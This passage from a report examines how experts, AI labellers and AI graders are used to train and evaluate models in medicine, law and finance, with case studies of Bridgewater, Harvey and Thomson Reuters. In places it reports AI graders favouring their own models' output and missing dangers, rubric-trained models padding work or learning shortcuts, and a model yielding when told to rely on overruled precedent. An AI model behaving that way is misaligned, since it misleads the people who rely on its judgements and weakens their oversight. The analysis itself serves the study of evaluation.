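Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest budgeting $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and a million filtered pairs. If specialists cost $10.50 per comparison, the $25,000 for human labels would buy about 2,400. Nobody has shown that 2,400 human labels are enough to guide the labelling of a million pairs.

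The researchers found that their annotators, who weren't domain experts, couldn't easily judge some of the prompts. Unless they paid for expert annotators, they considered AI models with search tools the only practical solution. Bridgewater used routing in specialist work to handle contested labels for its own custom model.

### Confident errors that nothing flags

Routing can correct only the errors that are flagged, and the most serious ones may show no sign of uncertainty. Suppose an AI labeller consistently prefers a fluent warfarin answer that leaves out the paracetamol warning. A reward model trained on its labels would learn the same preference and score that answer far above the one with the warning. RLTHF would treat these pairs as among the most reliable and use them to train the next reward model. If a few labels correctly favoured the answer with the warning, the method might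 reverse them without human review because they contradict the pattern.

Disagreement between crowd workers can be just as misleading. In the example of shared mistakes, 85% of workers agree on the wrong answer to items with a hidden flaw, while only 75% agree on the right answer to the easier ones. A developer who sent the most disputed items to a pharmacist would pay her to check labels that the majority already gets right.

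As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the labels that the reward model supports most strongly, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. If people often disagree with these labels, the developer rewrites the AI labeller's instructions. This would expose a labeller that misunderstood the whole task, but not one with a gap in its knowledge. In the routing example, 0.1% of the data is ten items. About 5% of the unflagged labels are wrong, so a random check of ten of them would find no error 58% of the time.

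A larger random check is more informative. For $3,000, experts could label 300 of the 7,500 unflagged items. They would find about 16 errors, an error rate of 5.3%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. If they found none, the rate would probably be below 1%. The errors may be more useful than the estimate. If a pharmacist finds an answer that lacks the paracetamol warning, the developer can search for every question about warfarin and send her those too.

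The developer can also send questions to experts by subject. If 300 of the 10,000 questions concern drug interactions, a pharmacist can check all of them for $3,000, even those whose cheap labels show no sign of doubt. This makes sense where one wrong answer could injure someone, but an expert has to identify the dangerous subjects in advance.

Routing also makes the expert's work harder, because she no longer sees the easy items. An expert who is right 95% of the time overall might be right 80% of the time on the doubtful quarter and always right on the rest. If she labelled everything, 5% of the labels in the dataset would be wrong, but with routing 9% would be. If the doubtful items also took her 12 minutes each instead of six, the cost would rise from $30,000 to $55,000. A developer can check the flagged items by having two experts label the same few hundred. Frequent disagreement would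 mean that the items are unusually hard or have no single right answer. If they have no single right answer, more expert labels won't settle them.

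## How far AI feedback can replace experts, and where experts can no longer judge

Routing sends fewer items to a pharmacist, but she still judges each one she receives. A developer can also have an AI model do the judging or write the training tasks. The pharmacist then writes a standard, judges a sample of items to test the model against, or reviews the model's finished work.

### AI labels based on written principles

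The best-known early example of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. Developers had been paying crowd workers to choose the less harmful of two answers. Bai's team had an AI model choose instead, using 16 short principles, one of which was to pick the answer that was as harmless and ethical as possible.

The model first answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. They then had it write pairs of answers, and an AI model judged which was better under another randomly chosen principle. If that model gave answer A a 20% probability of being better and answer B 80%, those probabilities became the label. A reward model learned from these labels much as it would from human ones.

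People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness. General principles work for requests that most people recognise as harmful. In a specialist field, a principle such as "choose the answer that is safer for the patient" leads to the right answer about warfarin only if the labelling model has already learned that paracetamol can interact with it. A pharmacist can add that fact to the principle, but the principle then becomes much like a rubric criterion.

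### What AI graders and synthetic tasks still need from experts

An AI grader applies a rubric, and someone has to check that it does so properly. In the workflow that *Thomson* (2026) describes, a program extracts the grading criteria from experts' annotations, and developers test the grader against the same annotations. If the experts contradict one another, both the criteria and the test are unreliable, so the workflow includes checking the experts' instructions for ambiguity before annotation begins.

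With synthetic tasks, a model writes the question or plays the user, and experts review the result. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for the suicide-risk test discussed earlier. Experts wrote the rubric, and AI models play the users and do the grading. Clinicians who later reviewed the simulated users had mixed views of how realistic they were.

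Reviewing also makes omissions hard to notice. A pharmacist can correct 500 model-written questions about warfarin one by one without realising that none mentions antibiotics. She would do better to list the situations the questions must cover before the model writes them.

### The 2024 study and GDPval

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared two models' answers to 25 questions in its field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25.

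The written explanations revealed a more serious problem. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed dangers like this and tended to favour the more detailed answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but newer models used as graders need testing for the same fault.

OpenAI tested a newer grader on much longer work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compared AI and human work without being told which was which, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with these experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8%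 of the time.

The grader did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. Some of these required internet access. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

### Why agreement between experts is the yardstick

No grader can agree with two experts who disagree with each other, so 100% is the wrong target. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

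p² + (1 − p)²

If there are no ties, GDPval's 70.8% agreement between experts implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. Even a perfect grader would therefore agree with any one of them only about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

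A fair comparison has to measure AI judges and experts against the same kind of rating. In *What Users Cannot See*, two AI judges agreed with the experts' average rating for endorsement (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) much more than the experts agreed with each other (0.40). According to the paper, this doesn't show that the AI judges did better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the rating easier to match.

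Experts who rarely agree with each other also set a low standard for an AI grader. Stanford (2026) reports that the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari's team disagreed most when users were suicidal or at risk of self-harm. A grader could agree with the psychiatrists on those cases as often as they agree with each other and still judge poorly where mistakes do the most harm.

### Measurements from 2026

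Three studies from 2026 compared AI graders with experts on research done by AI. For *The Alien Space of Science*, five people judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. For *InsightPro*, three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. For *Beyond Accuracy*, two experts rated 60 records of AI agents planning experiments.

| Study | Measure | AI grader with experts | Experts with one another |
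| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 68% | 58% |
| *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Correlation | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |

The first result looks best for AI graders but is the weakest evidence. It covers only ten pairs of reports, so the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the experts' 58% agreement is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

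*InsightPro* used GPT-6 Astra, a much newer grader than GDPval's. The grader matched the experts on every quality except soundness, which the experts also found hardest to agree on. Agreement was lowest, at 0.43, for the small model Qwen3.8-27B and rose with stronger graders. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests the opposite, although its margins of error overlap. The best graders now seem close to experts at ranking research ideas, but it is less clear that they can judge a long record of work.

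A high correlation also doesn't show that a grader can decide what is safe enough to release, since one that scored every answer two points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Where researchers had checked AI judges against people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. Li and colleagues warn that an AI judge may share the weaknesses of the model it grades.

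Results in law are mixed. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of 50 appeal cases. The experts' assessments correlated with the AI judge's at 0.77 on whether the verdict was consistent, but at 0.45 on whether the facts were. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between AI judges and a legal expert on 30 human rights cases, and the AI judges were often inconsistent about the same document. They were Gemma, Llama and Mixtral models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest graders.

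AI judges can agree with experts more closely than crowd workers do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges agreed with experts far more than the crowd workers' median rating did on the coherence, factual consistency and relevance of summaries. Neither the AI judges nor the crowd workers agreed with the experts on fluency.

### Rare errors behind a good average

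Suppose a pharmacist judges 1,000 answers and finds 20 of them dangerous. One AI grader agrees with her on 92% of the answers but approves all 20 dangerous ones, while another agrees with her on 90% and rejects all 20. A developer who looked only at average agreement would choose the first grader, and training would reward the dangerous answers.

Experts re-examined the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a human's, and rated about 3% of these failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and the catastrophic failures made up less than 2% of all its work. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none.

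A developer can instead have experts write or collect dangerous answers and test the grader only on those. If the grader catches 100 out of 100, it probably misses fewer than 3% of similar answers. The developer still needs experts to think of the dangers.

### When specialists can't keep up

Experts can set the standard for a grader only while they can judge the work themselves. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One specialist checking a manuscript a week, an optimistic pace for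 research mathematics, would need about 14 years to check the collection.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

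About 45% of the manuscripts included code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts included no Lean code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless version that also allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a valid statement, but it would not accept a proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more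 dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the main theorem at all. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the code doesn't confirm the main result, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

Even a theorem's statement can be too long to check easily. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. Those lines are far less work to check than the whole proof, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups.

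### What could do this job in medicine and law

Medicine and law have no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can write "this is the right treatment for this patient" as a statement that follows from agreed rules. But programs can check parts of the work. A database of drug interactions would catch the missing paracetamol warning, if pharmacists keep it up to date.

References are also easy to check in bulk. An AI-assisted audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, described by Retraction Watch, found that about one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist. Lawyers could check case citations in the same way. But a real source may still not support the claim it's cited for, and judging that takes a reader who understands both the source and the claim.

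Written guidelines can serve as an outside standard. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health on simulated patients, using guidelines from 56 medical societies to determine how urgently each one needed care. The tool showed crisis alerts inconsistently to users who described specific plans for self-harm, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Guidelines are less useful for a patient with three illnesses whose recommended treatments conflict.

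When there are too many conversations to read, experts usually define the failures and AI models look for them. Transluce's mental health test contained more than a million messages, which would take a clinician over eight years of full-time work to read at one minute each. AI models can read that many, but the method's accuracy depends on the AI graders, whose weaknesses are described above.

Real outcomes are the most independent check, but they arrive late and partly reflect luck. A patient can recover despite bad advice, and a lawyer can lose a case despite a sound argument. A developer would therefore need many similar cases to learn much from outcomes, and it can't ethically wait for patients to be harmed before correcting a model.

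### Experts helped by AI critiques

An AI model can also point out possible mistakes and leave the verdict to a person. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code, partly by using bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose. For naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

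CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so in this experiment they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

Doctors have been less successful at rejecting bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

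*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern among 457 clinicians. They diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, AI predictions would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth came from a biased model. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did little to reduce the harm from biased predictions.

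Both medical studies gave doctors a suggested verdict, which may be more misleading than a critique they can check. If a critique says that answer A leaves out the paracetamol interaction, the pharmacist can look that interaction up, whereas "Answer B is better" gives her nothing to verify. If she also records her own verdict before seeing the AI's, the developer can measure how often the AI changes her mind and in which direction.

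OpenAI used AI models to flag possible faults in the tasks experts had written for GDPval, and told the experts to treat this feedback as a suggestion. The radiologists' results suggest that such an instruction may not be enough. A developer could mix in a few critiques it knows to be false, as it does with gold items, and see which experts accept them.

### Whether demand for experts will shrink or move

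Demand for experts could shrink because a developer with a good AI grader needs few expert verdicts. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take them about 18,000 hours. If an AI grader made the comparisons and experts checked it on 300 of them, the experts would need only about 545 hours, or 3% as much time. Developers would then have to run about 33 times as many projects to keep total demand the same.

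Better models will probably reduce that share further, since stronger graders agreed more with experts in *InsightPro*. Experts no longer have to grade work that a program like Lean can check. xAI's reported hiring freeze fits this prediction, but its cause is unknown.

The opposite argument is that each advance in grading leaves experts with a harder job. Training changes the mistakes models make, so a grader tested on last year's answers may fail on this year's, and developers have to keep testing. Longer tasks also take longer to judge. Experts and AI graders both had the most trouble with soundness, which a developer can hardly leave unchecked. In mathematics, Lean has shifted specialists' attention from the steps of a proof to the definitions behind it. Recent investment in Mercor suggests that investors expect demand for experts to last.

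The two arguments are about different kinds of work. Routine comparisons between short answers are the easiest to automate, and the pharmacists and lawyers who make them have the most to lose. The harder work of setting standards, finding dangerous failures and checking definitions will probably last longer, but it needs fewer, more experienced people. Total demand could still grow if developers keep adding fields without a tested grader, such as the care of rare diseases or the law of smaller countries. Mercor's headline figures don't separate routine comparisons from this harder work, so they can't settle the question.

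## Custom models trained on one organisation's expertise: three cases

Some organisations use their experts' judgement to train their own models. They start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further for their own tasks and standards, producing a custom post-train. In 2026 three companies published detailed accounts of such models: the investment firm Bridgewater, the legal software company Harvey, and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency. Bridgewater's model filters documents, Harvey's carries out long legal assignments, and Thomson Reuters built a general model with extra training in law, tax and journalism.

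### Bridgewater's document filter

Bridgewater's investors receive more articles, research reports and emails than they can read, so the firm wanted a model to pick out what matters. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater's researchers wrote in June 2026, describes six tasks. In three, the model judges relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. In the other three, it separates new content from boilerplate, either by finding where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email, or by deciding whether a research document contains any one-off analysis and, if so, on which page it ends.

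Investors find these tasks trivial, but versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged only about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the questions. For example, news of a small company's stock market listing is clearly financial but hardly interests an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better when they could sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant.

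Changes like this raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods of improving the prompts didn't raise it further. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would rely on a model every day. Waiting for better models didn't look promising, since GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate.

Bridgewater therefore decided to train a model. It first bought labels from vendors whose raters weren't investors, but models trained on those labels did poorly. When the researchers read a model's reasoning, they realised that the labels were often wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and had it answer the same items. Investors reviewed only the items on which the model's answer differed from the label.

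This works because a model learns patterns that hold across many labels. If the vendors' raters marked most small listings as uninteresting and a few as interesting, the model would learn the usual label, and its predictions would differ from the raters' labels on the exceptions. Like the other forms of routing, the method misses errors that the raters made consistently. It also fails if the model memorises its training labels, since its predictions would then match all of them. Thinking Machines doesn't report how many items the investors reviewed or how often they changed the label.

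### Bridgewater's training recipe and results

The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines sells. They began with GRPO, the algorithm often used with rubric scores, and then made three changes. Each training batch came from a single task, with the six tasks taking turns. A different loss function, CISPO, capped the influence of any one token on an update. The third change was a penalty for straying from a "teacher", which was an earlier copy of the model:

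adjusted reward = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

If the model gives every token in its answer twice the probability the teacher does, the average difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the reward for a correct answer would fall from 1 to 0.93. Every 20 steps, the current model replaced the teacher only if it had just reached a new best score on a separate set of validation items.

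| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B with standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model with expert-written prompts | 78.2% |
| Final recipe without taking turns between tasks | 72.2% |
| Final recipe without the new loss function | 74.6% |
| Final recipe without the teacher | 72.4% |
| Final recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |
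| Final recipe | 84.7% |

The final model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model, and each task cost 13.8 times less to run. Good labels alone weren't enough, since Qwen with standard GRPO still scored below the best prompted model. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the score to roughly that of standard GRPO, so the changes seem to have worked only in combination.

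The study doesn't include a model trained with the final recipe on the vendors' uncorrected labels, which would show what the investors contributed. It also gives no test size or margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 6.5-point lead is. The models are scored against the investors' own labels, but Thinking Machines doesn't report how often two investors agree. If they agree on 85% of items, the model already agrees with either of them as often as they agree with each other. The frontier models were only prompted, while Qwen was trained on the firm's labels.

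### How a model can learn what experts can't put into words

Bridgewater gives the example of two Financial Times stories. In one, President Trump insists that Greenland is his. In the other, US stocks fall sharply after he threatens new tariffs on China. The investors consider only the second relevant. An instruction such as "keep geopolitical news that could affect markets" would keep both. An investor could add that the model should ignore threats nobody takes seriously, but would then have to explain how to recognise one.

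Labelling lets her convey her judgement without explaining it. Each label records only a verdict, but thousands of verdicts contain patterns. Training rewards the model whenever its verdict matches hers, so it comes to rely on whatever in the text predicts her choice. That might be a reported fall in share prices, a specific date for a tariff, or a mocking tone. Neither she nor the researchers need to know which of these she responds to. Labels also let a program check the model's verdicts against hers.

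This works only if the investor's verdicts are fairly consistent and the clues to them are in the text. If she keeps the tariff story because the firm owns Chinese shares, a model given only the article can't learn her reason. The model may also learn a shortcut. If most of the relevant articles in the training data come from one section of a newspaper, it can score well by recognising that section, and it will make mistakes when the section changes.

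Bridgewater's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Half of the tasks involve boilerplate, where the model may only have learned the firm's conventions about where a page break belongs. The three relevance tasks are more informative. Their average F1 score rose from 55.2% to 89.0% with standard GRPO and to 93.0% with the final recipe. Most of that improvement therefore came from ordinary training on the labels, while the later changes probably helped more with the boilerplate tasks.

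### Harvey's Tenet

Labels like Bridgewater's suit short answers. A legal assignment can take hours and produce several documents, so Harvey used rubrics to train Tenet, which it released as a research preview. Tenet is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey trained it with Fireworks, which provides the computing infrastructure.

The training set has about 1,750 simulated assignments, which Harvey calls environments. Each begins with a request of around 50 words, written as if by a partner in a law firm. The model also gets a folder of client documents. Some of these matter little, and the important facts are spread across several of the others. The model searches the folder, reads the documents, drafts its work and saves the finished version, sometimes over more than 1,000 turns.

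A rubric then breaks a partner's review into yes-or-no criteria, 50 on average and several hundred for the largest assignments. They cover facts, conclusions, citations, recommendations and formatting, and each applies to a particular file. Harvey used data from synthetic, public and expert sources, but no customer data. Mercor and other suppliers built the expert datasets and corrected the synthetic ones. Harvey doesn't say how many rubrics the experts wrote from scratch.

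Another model, Kimi 2.6, graded the work. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of underlying legal issues solved, and a bonus for meeting every criterion. Harvey hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose the criteria count for 0.6, the issues for 0.4 and the bonus for 0.2, and that an assignment has five issues with ten criteria each. An issue counts as solved only when all ten of its criteria are met.

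| Draft | Criteria met | Issues solved | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses one criterion in every issue | 45 of 50 | 0 of 5 | 0.54 |
| Misses five criteria in one issue | 45 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 0.86 |
| Misses nothing | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 | 1.20 |

The first two drafts meet the same number of criteria, but a partner could use most of the second unchanged, while every part of the first needs correcting. Scoring by the share of criteria met still gives the model partial credit early in training, when it rarely solves a whole issue.

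The algorithm compared eight attempts at the same assignment. When their scores were nearly tied, the grader marked them again so training wouldn't reinforce a random difference. A small extra term favoured shorter documents, which should reduce the padding that rubrics tend to encourage. The run used about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips over two months and trained a relatively small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

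### How much Tenet improved

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAB, assignments fully passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, assignments fully passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench hard subset, criteria met | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| Cost per LAB assignment | $5.62 | $5.92 |

LAB, the Legal Agent Benchmark, is Harvey's own public test, with more than 1,200 assignments in 24 areas of law. Fireworks explains that an assignment passes only if the work meets every criterion, because one omission can make a legal document useless. Tenet passed almost twice as many held-out assignments as Kimi K3 at nearly the same cost. Dividing the cost by the pass rate gives about $52 per passed assignment with Kimi K3 and $30 with Tenet, though a lawyer would still have to check which assignments had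 passed.

The smaller gain on LAB Contracts is weak evidence. The test has 50 held-out assignments, so two percentage points equal one assignment.

On APEX Agents, a Mercor test that wasn't part of the training, much of the improvement came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions. Tenet ran in Harvey's harness. Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's harness and 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the harness used for Tenet. On that basis, the harness accounts for 8.7 points of the difference between the models and training for 6.5.

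Redline Bench is a cleaner comparison. Tenet hadn't trained on it either, and ran in the standard harness of the benchmark's developer, Crosby. The gain of about six points is therefore good evidence that the training carried over to other legal work.

PRBench consists of difficult professional questions rather than long assignments. The change on its 250 hardest questions wasn't statistically significant. Harvey also tested Tenet on older collections of legal questions and concluded that the training had improved the model's ability to carry out assignments without changing its knowledge of law. That is plausible, since the training tasks supplied the relevant documents and rewarded the model for using them well. To teach a model more law, a firm would probably need different data.

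### Why the untrained model scored 10.8% and 26.7% on the same benchmark

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the untrained Kimi K3 a score of 26.7% on LAB. That is higher than Harvey's figure for Tenet, but the scores come from different harnesses and graders, so the gap does not show that training made the model worse. According to Harvey, Artificial Analysis runs models in its own harness, Stirrup, and grades their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 10.8% comes from another testing firm, Vals AI, which uses its own infrastructure and slightly different grading instructions.

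The harness can change the work itself. A model that searches a folder more easily will find more of the facts its rubric requires. The grader can change the score for identical work, and an all-or-nothing measure greatly magnifies small differences in strictness. If an assignment has 50 criteria and a model meets each of them independently with probability p, it passes with probability p⁵⁰:

| Share of criteria the grader accepts | Assignments fully passed |
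| --- | --- |
| 95.7% | about 11% |
| 96.8% | about 20% |
| 97.4% | about 27% |

A grader that accepts fewer than two extra criteria in every hundred could therefore explain the whole difference between 10.8% and 26.7%. Real failures tend to cluster in the hardest assignments, so the true shares are probably lower, but a slightly more lenient grader would still raise the pass rate a good deal. Artificial Analysis' score doesn't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the grader.

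The same problem affects Harvey's main result, though less severely. Harvey ran Tenet in the standard LAB harness, adding a tool for declaring the work finished. It took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI, whose method was closer to Harvey's own. Vals AI considers its changes purely technical, but the measure is so sensitive that running both models in one harness with one grader would have been a much better test.

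### Harvey's specialised models

Harvey also trained models for narrower jobs, and mentions no new expert labels in describing their training. In one test, a model reviews up to 80 million tokens of company documents before a merger and reports the risks. The best existing system Harvey tested met 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached 46.1% in a harness where a main model hands parts of the search to sub-agents. Training it on its own most thorough attempts raised its score to 60.1%, mostly because it learned to delegate more of the reading.

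Harvey trained GLM-5.2 on synthetic and public data to extract facts from thousands of contracts into tables. The trained model beat the strongest competing models by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost. A third model practised on a law firm's simulated files in advance by generating its own exercises, which cut the tokens it used in completed searches by 58%. Much of the difficulty in these jobs is searching thoroughly and citing the right passage, which a model can practise with little help from a lawyer.

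### How Thomson Reuters turned lawyers' work into training data

Thomson Reuters employs around 1,500 attorney-editors, who write the legal analysis that it sells. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes how the company used their expertise. Partner-level lawyers worked full time for months on rubrics for the hardest research questions, where a good answer might need 15 components and a plausible but incomplete one might have only nine. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between answers for a particular client, jurisdiction and stage of a case.

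The company also recruited lawyers fresh from commercial practice, because they know what clients care about. For example, an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, is among the most heavily negotiated clauses in most commercial contracts but is usually unimportant in a non-disclosure agreement. A model that has learned only legal doctrine may flag it as equally important in both.

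*Thomson*, the technical report on the model of the same name, describes how the team trained the large version, starting from Qwen3.5-397B. The team first adjusted how the model answered questions on contested political subjects. Experts edited or rewrote its answers according to a public set of principles, and each revised answer formed a preference pair with the original.

The researchers then trained the model on 200 billion tokens, in roughly equal parts company documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents, and general text to preserve its other skills. This still damaged some abilities, so they blended the new parameters with the old ones. They then used preference training and reinforcement learning, skipping a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because it made the model forget too quickly.

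Specialists wrote questions they would actually ask an AI model about everyday legal work. They received very little instruction, so that the questions would sound natural. They had to write within their own area, have a clear idea of the right answer, and work without help from a language model. The team mapped questions by meaning and steered collection towards regions where existing training data was thin. The experts' questions formed a dense cluster in an area that public training data barely covered.

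An AI grader scored the answers on four to six criteria, each from 1 to 7, and combined the scores with a geometric mean. A draft contract that scored 7, 7, 7 and 1 would have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of about 4.3, so the weak criterion lowers the combined score more. If the model produced the wrong type of document, the reward was zero, even if the document was well written.

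The team also used expertise already in the company's publications. A program picked a passage with enough substance and had a model write a question that the passage answered. The model in training then reasoned about the question without seeing the passage, while a second model that could see it gave one hint at a time. Another model with access to the passage picked better and worse answers to form preference pairs. A lawyer had written the passage used as the answer key, but no lawyer took part at this stage.

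Kardos-Nyheim thinks the most valuable judgement is made between the first draft and the published article, when an editor decides which authorities to reject and why a claim should be narrowed. Editors rarely write this down. Lawyers' choices between answers can capture some of it, as Bridgewater's labels did, provided the lawyers apply similar standards. Otherwise, he warns, the model learns an average of incompatible standards that is vaguely acceptable to everyone.

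To limit this, *Thomson* recommends that experts label five to ten deliberately difficult examples alone before discussing them, with a neutral colleague to break deadlocks. After the full round, only the disputed items go back for review. The experts who stayed with the project longest also proposed new training tasks and pointed out flaws in data collection plans.

### What Thomson gained and lost

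The developers gave every model the same prompts, graders and tools. Thomson averaged 78.5 across 24 test categories, compared with 73.0 for the Qwen model it was built from and 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. On law alone, Thomson scored 78.4 and the Qwen model 73.3. On LAB, they scored 85.7 and 70.6. These LAB scores aren't comparable with Tenet's 19.7%, because the scoring here evidently gives credit for partly completed assignments. Kimi K3 scored 83.7 without further training.

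The 5.5-point gain in the overall average overstates the improvement in professional skill, because about a third of it comes from one category, political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Long documents and LAB account for nearly another third.

The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The largest drop, from 54.0 to 48.3, was on Terminal-Bench, where a model operates a computer by typing commands. The developers hadn't aimed to improve coding, but *Thomson* acknowledges that the loss could affect other work, because models increasingly use general computer skills to complete professional tasks.

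The robustness score, based on two legal tests, fell from 66.7 to 60.3. This decline may matter more to lawyers than the one in coding, which the report describes as the only domain with mild forgetting. Thomson improved from 52.7 to 57.9 on the test of whether a model notices that a question lacks essential facts. The other test checks whether a model resists when a user tells it to rely on a precedent that a later court has overruled. If the two tests count equally, the score on this second test must have fallen from about 81 to 63.

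The evidence on citations is also mixed. Kardos-Nyheim emphasises that the citations in Thomson's research reports supported 83% of claims, compared with 65% and 68% for leading models searching the open web. In the technical report's tests, where all models had the same research tools, the untrained Qwen scored 85% and Claude Opus 4.8 86%. Most of the advantage over the open web therefore seems to come from the company's databases. Training did raise the reports' completeness score from 0.82 to 0.87.

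### The lawyers' blind comparison

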